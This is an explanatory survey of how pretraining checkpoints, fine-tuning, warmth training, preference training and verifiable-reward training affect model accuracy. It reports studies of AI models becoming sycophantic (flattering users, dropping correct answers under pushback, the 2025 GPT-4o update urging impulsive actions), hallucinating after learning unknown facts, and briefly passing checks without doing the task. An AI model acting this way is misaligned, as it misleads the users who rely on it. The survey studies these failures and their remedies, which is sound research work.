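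The study also left out reinforcement learning, and it measured accuracy and prediction but not abstention, calibration or consistency, so it doesn't show that overtraining causes hallucination. But because the OLMo-1B checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss wasn't the best one after post-training, developers of small models have a reason to save checkpoints late in pretraining, put several through the same post-training and compare the finished models.

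### Variation between training runs

Two models with the same size, data and settings still differ if their random seeds differ, because the seed can determine the initial weights and the order of the training text. *PolyPythias* (2025) measured the effect of the seed by adding 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of open models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Benchmark performance, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across seeds.

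This is reassuring about large differences between models, but not about small ones. Suppose a benchmark score is normally distributed across seeds, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by at least two points about 16% of the time. Averaging three seeds for each recipe would lower that chance to about 1.4%. Outlier runs make single comparisons riskier still. If one run in ten goes badly for no obvious reason, a comparison of two runs has a 19% chance of including at least one bad run.

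Much of the evidence about training comes from single runs. Springer and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning of OLMo-1B but used checkpoints from one pretraining run, so a model pretrained with another seed might start to decline earlier or later. Their experiments with small models make the general mechanism more credible, but not the figure of 2.5 trillion tokens. The model families in Zhou and colleagues' study also have only one pretraining run per size. That is enough to show a broad trend across many models, but not to interpret a small difference between two neighbouring sizes.

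Two models trained with different random seeds might also have the same accuracy but fail on different questions. Replacing one with the other could then break an arrangement such as the airline's, which passes travel-agent questions to a person. Developers who retrain a model should therefore compare its errors with the old model's, question by question.

Scores vary between tests of the same finished model as well as between training runs. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of models that automate medical assessment, ran 12 models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run, so a single test could have ranked them among the best. The study also cites a re-evaluation in which single-run leaderboards put at least one pair of models in the wrong order 83% of the time, compared with the majority result from three runs.

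Repeating a test takes little compute, so a team should test more than once. It usually can't repeat a full pretraining run, but it can train a smaller model with several seeds to estimate how much benchmark scores vary. The estimate may not carry over exactly to the full-sized model. Even so, if the small models' scores differ by two points from seed to seed, the team should not choose a recipe for the large model just because that recipe scored one point higher.

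## Supervised fine-tuning on new facts and on tone

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model can pick up habits from the example responses as well as their content. Suppose an example pairs the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County". If the model has already learned this fact, the example trains it to state facts it has learned. Otherwise, the example may teach it the fact, but may also teach it to name a plausible place whenever a question is unfamiliar. Similarly, a reply that comforts a worried user may teach a model to be kind, or to avoid telling people that they are wrong.

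### How new facts disturb old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, already knew. They used simple questions about people, places and works, and asked each question in ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token, plus 16 randomly sampled answers.

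A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and "maybe known" if it was right with only some of them. A fact was "weakly known" if only randomly sampled answers were ever right, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong. Unknown facts made up 36% of the total. The "unknown" label seems accurate, since no fine-tuned model later got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

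The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share of unknown facts. The training and test sets had no subjects or answers in common, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula fits the results well:

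$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set consists of unknown facts and the model learns them all, its expected accuracy drops by about four points.

The damage is clearer on facts that the model knew well. After training on unknown facts alone, it still got 95.6% of the highly known questions right if the researchers stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on types of question not in the training set. For example, training on questions such as "Where is X located?" made the model worse at answering "Who founded Y?". Gekhman and colleagues think this is probably because the model learns a general habit of giving answers not based on its knowledge.

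### Stopping early, dropping facts or relabelling them

Stopping at the peak avoids most of the harm, because the model has not yet learned many of the unknown facts. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference when training stopped there. After 50 passes, removing them helped a great deal, and it helped more when the set had contained more of them.

Fine-tuning only on the facts that a model knows best would be a mistake. Early-stopped models scored 43.6% on the whole test set after training on maybe-known facts, which the model recalls unreliably, compared with 40.5% after training on highly known ones. Most of the gain came from other maybe-known facts, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Training on such facts apparently helps a model recall similar ones.

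The researchers also tried keeping the unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". The table shows the results, as shares of all test questions, for a training set in which half the facts were unknown.

| Answer given for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Stopped early | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| The correct answer | 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
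| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

With early stopping, relabelling lowered accuracy by about seven points but removed more than half of the wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses one point, the score per 100 questions rises from −14 to +14. But relabelling alone is not enough to teach a model when to abstain. The relabelled model declined at least 41% of the questions when only about 33% were unknown, so it must have declined some that it had a chance of getting right.

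These results come from one model and short answers to factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues did not test long replies, which can mix known and unknown facts.

### Forgetting in newer models

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

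They then tried self-distillation, which lets a model learn new facts but penalises it for changing its predictions too much. The researchers first train the model on known facts for one pass and freeze a copy of it, the teacher. The original, now the student, continues training on all the facts with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})$$

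L_task is the usual next-token loss. The KL term measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, averaged over the tokens in the training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used λ = 1 and rescaled the probabilities before comparing them.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 95% | 78% |
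| Self-distillation | about 93% or more | 91% |
| Updating only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Standard SFT on known facts only | none in the set | 96% |

A developer who wants a model to learn the format of the examples but not their facts can update only the attention layers. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves worked less well than self-distillation and left accuracy on old facts at 84% or lower.

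Both methods also reduced forgetting with more realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on old facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard SFT, 1.7 below with self-distillation and 0.9 below with attention-only training. On a test of instruction following, self-distillation did slightly better than standard SFT (52.3% against 50.5%), but attention-only training did worse (47.2%).

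### Why learning one fact can erase another

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the forgetting mainly to interference between similar facts rather than to a habit of guessing. To test this, they taught the model that invented places were in particular countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts about places with realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With codes, it never fell by more than four points. With 10,000 facts, names that were part code caused an intermediate amount of forgetting.

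A simplified model of memory explains the pattern. Each place has an internal representation, and learning a fact about one place also shifts the answers for places with similar representations. If Bergadena is in Greece, the model becomes a little more likely to put Milan there too. The risk of forgetting an old fact h after learning M new ones increases with

$$\frac{\eta}{m_h}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{1h}^2+\rho_{2h}^2+\dots+\rho_{Mh}^2}{d}}$$

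where η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions in a representation, and ρ_jh is the similarity between new subject j and old subject h. The margin m_h is how far the right answer was ahead of its closest rival before fine-tuning. Doubling every similarity does as much damage as learning four times as many facts. The researchers use the formula to predict which facts are most at risk, not how many the model will forget.

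The experiment with codes is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. A model might learn to guess, but only on questions that contain a strange code. The tests also covered only facts the model had known well, while such a habit would show up mainly on questions the model should decline. A developer who uses self-distillation may therefore still need to train the model to abstain.

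New facts also do more harm when concentrated in one area. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that hallucination depended less on the overall share of new facts than on whether all the facts of some type were new. Learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question, and this effect spread to questions with similar wording. A training set with only 5% new facts could still cause hallucinations if that 5% includes every example about, say, drug doses.

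### Training a model to sound warmer

SFT can also reduce accuracy when developers try to change only the tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations in the voice of a close, supportive friend while preserving the facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, then compared the warm versions with the original models on open-ended questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

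The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. But scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math problems, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only these benchmarks would usually have missed the increase in errors.

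The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user said they were sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, which models can also learn from human ratings. Not all of the 11 points are sycophancy, because the gap was an estimated 7.6 points even when the user stated no belief. The false belief therefore added about 3.4 points.

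The increases in error rate differ between models and contexts, which explains why these averages seem to conflict with the paper's abstract, which reports increases of "+10 to +30 percentage points". *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, sets out these differences. The table shows some of the increases, in percentage points.

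| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The full breakdown has 18 contexts for each model. Only about a third of the increases reach 10 points, and nearly all of those come from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The abstract's range therefore describes the larger effects, not the typical effect. Sadness narrowed the gap for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, so it does not always make things worse.

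The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a press release about the study, adds to the confusion by reporting "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". A percentage increase is different from an increase in percentage points. If a model goes from 10 errors per 100 questions to 16, its error rate rises by 6 percentage points, but it makes 60% more mistakes. The average relative increase in the study was about 60%.

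### What the controls rule out

The results on MMLU and GSM8K make a general loss of ability unlikely. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the original models, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on cold, concise rewrites of these conversations to check whether any fine-tuning on them would do the same damage. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warm style caused the damage, at least in these three models. The researchers did not train a cold version of Mistral-Small, which had the largest increase in error rate on plain questions.

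The cold replies were also more direct than the warm ones, so the two sets differed in more than warmth. Using controls based on the same data, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) attributes much of the loss after SFT on ShareGPT, the collection that Ibrahim and colleagues used, to a shift away from the model's earlier training distribution and not to the warm rewriting. The cold models' results seem to contradict this, since those models trained on the same conversations without a similar loss. But rewriting the replies to be short and factual may have helped on factual tests. It will be hard to say how much of the 7.43 points is due to warmth until someone trains the same models on the original replies as well as the warm and cold rewrites.

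Telling models to be warm in a system prompt, the text a developer puts before the conversation, had mixed effects on accuracy. In the earlier version of the study, these instructions lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief, but raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points. So a warm tone does not always make a model less accurate, and a prompt's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

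The error rates also leave out most refusals. According to the earlier version of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper, Llama-8B declined 708 of 14,000 medical prompts before warmth training and 56 afterwards. For Llama-70B, the number fell from 633 to 50. Some of the new medical errors may therefore be answers to questions that the original models would have declined. Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, however, declined more trivia questions after the training.

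Nobody has shown that the persona training behind commercial chatbots has the same effect. The five models date from 2024, and large developers can reward accuracy and warmth together instead of relying on SFT alone. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every method would produce this trade-off, but they expect many makers of companion apps to use simple fine-tuning like theirs. However, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* found that reinforcement learning for empathy, a more elaborate method, also weakened factual recall.

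*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations and found that they were still often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but they failed more often to validate users when validation was appropriate. About half of these new failures were severe. Because the study compared prompts, it can't show whether training for warmth had caused the sycophancy.

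### Choosing examples and checking the results

Before fine-tuning, a team should find out which facts in its examples the base model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues' method would require the model to generate 1.7 million short answers for 10,000 questions. Using fewer prompts would reduce the computation but mislabel more known facts as unknown. For long replies, the team first has to pick out the factual claims, which Kaplan and colleagues did with a language model. The team should then count the unknown facts in each subject area, since all the facts in one area can be unknown even when the overall share is low.

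How to handle the unknown facts depends on why they are in the set. If they are incidental, the team can drop them or update only the attention layers, then check that the model still follows instructions well. If they are there to show the limits of the model's knowledge, the team can relabel them, and should check how often the model declines questions it could previously answer. If the model must learn them, self-distillation is the best-supported choice here, although retrieval is usually better for facts that change.

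In every case, the team needs a separate test set of facts that the base model knew, including some that resemble the new ones. Testing every checkpoint on this set shows when the model starts to forget them. Early stopping is less useful when the training set covers many tasks, because the best stopping point may differ by task.

A team that rewrites replies in a warmer tone should also check whether the rewrites have dropped or softened any corrections. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals. Even if a sample of 50 contains no errors, as many as 6% of all the rewrites could still be faulty, or about 220 of their 3,667 replies. The team should then train one model on the original replies and another on the warm ones, with the same settings, to separate the effect of the tone from that of the conversations.

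Both models should answer the same questions asked neutrally, with a false belief added, with a sad remark added, and with both added. Some tests should run for several turns, because 94% of the sycophantic failures cited in *FIGS* came after the first reply. If the warm model does worse, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer. They have not tested this, so the team would have to repeat the comparison and check that the model hasn't become cold towards people who need support.

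## Training on human preferences

Friendly example replies can teach a model to agree too readily, and preference training can do the same without any examples to imitate. Raters choose between two responses, and if they slightly favour responses that agree with the user, training can turn that preference into a strong habit.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

Suppose a user writes, "I think antibiotics will cure my flu." One response agrees, and another explains that antibiotics don't work against viruses. A rater picks the better one. From thousands of such choices, the reward model learns to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

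$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores should each win half the time. A response that scores 0.5 higher should win 62% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher should win 88%. If y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected, training lowers the average of

$$-\log P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)$$

If raters choose the response that agrees with the user 62% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.5 higher than the alternative, whether or not the user was right.

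Next, the developer tunes the language model to earn high scores without changing too much. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The first term is the average reward. As in self-distillation, the KL term penalises the model for moving away from the frozen copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for the ideal result:

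$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

π*(y|x) is the probability that the ideal tuned model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability before tuning. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each value by the total for all responses makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the model agrees with the user about the antibiotics 10% of the time and corrects the user 90% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 9. The agreeing answer gets 0.5 more reward. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the model then agrees 94% of the time, even though the raters favoured agreement by only 62 to 38. The table shows how the result depends on β.

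| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |

The same process can remove errors. If the correction earned 0.5 more reward instead, agreement would fall from 10% to less than 0.1% with a β of 0.1.

This amplification also occurs with DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, rearranges the formula to express the reward through the probabilities of the two models, as β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Ideally, DPO produces the same model as training with a separate reward model, so a bias in the ratings still affects the model.

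### Early evidence that ratings favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are long out of date, but researchers are still testing the study's explanation for this behavior.

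The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a set of human preference data from Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, then used these features to predict which response the raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses. Even a six-point advantage can have a large effect in training. A response that is chosen 56% of the time has 0.24 more reward than the alternative, which would raise a 10% probability to 55% if β were 0.1.

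Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They had it score responses to 266 common misconceptions, and it scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had selected each false response from 4,096 attempts, which made these responses unusually persuasive.

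Optimising for this reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the model adopted fewer wrong answers suggested by users and repeated fewer of their mistakes about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated more of users' mistakes, and its feedback on arguments became more biased by whether users said they liked or disliked them. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed too.

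### When optimisation makes sycophancy worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the effect can go either way. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model agrees before tuning. Let m_A be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses and m_C the average over correcting ones. The probability of agreement changes by

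$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_A-m_C)}{p\,m_A+(1-p)\,m_C}$$

Sycophancy increases if m_A exceeds m_C. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief has some protection because p(1 − p) is close to zero. If it agreed with the antibiotics claim once in 10,000 responses instead of once in ten, the same training would raise that rate to only about 1.5%. This gives developers a reason to teach a model to correct users before preference training begins.

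Raters can also favour agreement in most comparisons without making the model more sycophantic. Suppose an agreeing response beats each of nine ordinary corrections 60% of the time but loses to an excellent tenth correction 99% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the corrections have a higher average reward than it does. Strong optimisation would favour the excellent correction even more. Similarly, a few very appealing sycophantic responses could make the model more sycophantic even if raters favoured corrections in most comparisons.

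Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a false belief to each of a set of factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Using a reward model to select the best of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The researchers instructed the model to agree or correct, so its responses may differ from what it would write without those instructions. But they also found that a model trained by RLHF was more sycophantic than its SFT version.

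### How much of the bias comes from raters

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. For this reason, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three sets of human preference data. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

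| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People often preferred agreement most strongly where it was appropriate. Results for false claims varied. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable response had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses. The more agreeable response had a two-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study their differing values.

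Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the claim that models flatter people because raters generally like flattery. But a weak preference in the data can strongly affect the model. When one response in HH-RLHF was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it 59% of the time, close to the 62% in the antibiotics example. The researchers did not train models on the three datasets, and they acknowledge that a model could learn to associate reward with agreement in general even if most of the agreement in its training data was justified.

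Comparisons that don't depend on human raters can also make models sycophantic. In the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and persisted through RLVR, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The researchers then trained 15 models by DPO on responses from different pairs of teacher models. The more sycophantic the teacher that wrote the chosen responses was than the one that wrote the rejected responses, the more sycophantic the new model became. A developer who takes preference data from other models should therefore test those models for sycophancy, even if the data look neutral.

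SFT may be partly to blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which disputes the focus on preference training, notes that the recipe for the same Olmo 3 model uses about 17 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, counting repeated passes. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that base models rarely give up a correct answer when a user merely challenges it, but post-trained models do. This suggests that post-training is responsible but doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

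Developers increasingly use AI judges instead of people, but the judges' instructions can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 values they had chosen as likely to cause this problem. Claude's instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite.

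After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge emphasised the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000. By contrast, 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the risk depends on the judge's instructions. With neutral instructions, the rate was 37.9%, which suggests that most of this model's sycophancy had another source.

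### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The ChatGPT update that increased sycophancy added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

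An invented example shows how a small change in weighting could do this. Suppose an answer that agrees with the user scores 0.3 lower than a correction on the main signal but 0.9 higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings the rest, the agreeing answer scores 0.06 lower overall, but if the main signal's share drops to 70%, it scores 0.06 higher. With a β of 0.1, an initial 10% chance of agreement falls to about 6% in the first case and rises to about 17% in the second.

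The update's results in OpenAI's usual offline evaluations, which include mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the release tests tracked it. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because users had responded well.

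The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they partly measured the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in these tests, so a model trained to earn good ratings should do well even if its advice has become worse. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its written rules for its models already had a section against it, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler noted (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

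By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also said that it would change its release process by adding sycophancy tests and treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It planned an optional early testing phase for users and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment, and its account includes no comparison of models trained with and without each change. The new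 reward signal is a likely cause, but its share of the effect is unknown.

### How a personality reward spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives better evidence of how a reward can create a habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. Investigators later found that 66.7% of mentions came from the optional "Nerdy" personality, which was used for only 2.5% of responses. The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it.

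OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for a nerdy style tended to give higher scores to responses with these words. Developers applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as the words became more common in those responses, their frequency rose by almost the same proportion in responses without that prompt.

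Reusing the model's responses as training data may have strengthened its habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, since OpenAI found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The words were mostly harmless, but rewarding a supportive companion personality could presumably spread unwarranted agreement in the same way.

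### Errors that preference training reduces

Preference training also makes models more reliable in some ways. RLHF has reduced hallucination but not eliminated it, according to *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a review by Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025). When Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to select from its responses, the selected responses were more truthful. DPO greatly reduced toxicity in models whose pretraining data included posts from 4chan. A short round of preference training corrected repetitive loops in the K2 Team's small models.

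Raters easily notice toxic language and endless repetition, but factual errors are often harder to spot. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Preference training should therefore work best on problems that raters can recognise without research.

### Remedies and their measured effects

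One option is to improve the ratings. Sharma and colleagues asked five crowd workers to compare each persuasive false response with a helpful correction. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They had no access to the internet or fact-checking tools, so the result shows a weakness in unaided raters more than in people generally. Adding more raters may not help if they share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may make the same mistakes, which checks of agreement between raters would miss.

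Shapira and colleagues suggest that the people who write the prompts should not also rate the responses, because someone with a false belief may reward answers that agree with it. They have not tested this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking whether the data reward agreement with false claims and rebalancing the data if necessary, but they have not measured how rebalancing affects a trained model.

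A separate reward for accuracy has clearer potential. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues told a model to write sycophantic responses and then selected the best of 4,096 for each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic when Claude 2's reward model chose them, compared with about 25% when a hypothetical judge that always preferred the truth did. Real accuracy checks will be less reliable than that judge. Even a perfect judge can't select a truthful response if the model never produces one, so developers may also need to add good corrections to the SFT data.

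Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy:

$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_A}{m_C}\right)$$

In the antibiotics example, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the agreeing answer's advantage and leaves the probability of agreement at 10%. Their derivation is theoretical, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected among responses. The penalty requires software that recognises both false beliefs and subtle agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the software's mistakes.

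Consistency training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant cues. The developer pairs a neutral question with a version that adds something like "I think the answer is London", then trains the model to respond to both the same way. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared training on the model's outputs with training on its internal activations. Training on outputs gave stronger protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, while training on activations caused almost no extra refusals of harmless requests.

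*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which tested four such methods on five models, measures the problem as

$$P(\text{suggested answer}\mid\text{cue})-P(\text{suggested answer}\mid\text{no cue})$$

If a model says "London" 5% of the time without the cue and 35% with it, the score is 0.30. An inaccurate model can still score zero if it gives the same wrong answer both times. Developers should leave out cues that contain evidence, since a model ought to change its answer when a user points out a mistake.

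Testing a model for sycophancy before release can stop a bad update, though it doesn't improve the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 prompts designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The models' rates of sycophancy ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so current training methods don't inevitably produce high levels of it. On average, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when they seemed open to it. Adding a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by seven percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini.

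A release test should therefore include stubborn users and, if the product has a memory feature, realistic user profiles. It should also cover personal advice. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that found sycophancy in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Teams should also add prompts in which the user is right. No claim in SycoDrift is labeled "valid", so a model that contradicted every user could get an excellent score.

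## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a model's answer with the right one, so flattery doesn't increase the reward as it can with human ratings. But the usual reward gives a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know, and a model can sometimes pass the program's check without doing the task.

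### How the reward changes the model

RLVR makes a model's attempts at a problem more probable if they pass the program's check. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, set out the simplest version, in which an attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training then tries to maximise

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\right]$$

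where x is the problem, y the right answer and z the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The sum covers every possible z, so any reasoning that ends in the right answer counts in full, whether or not it is sound.

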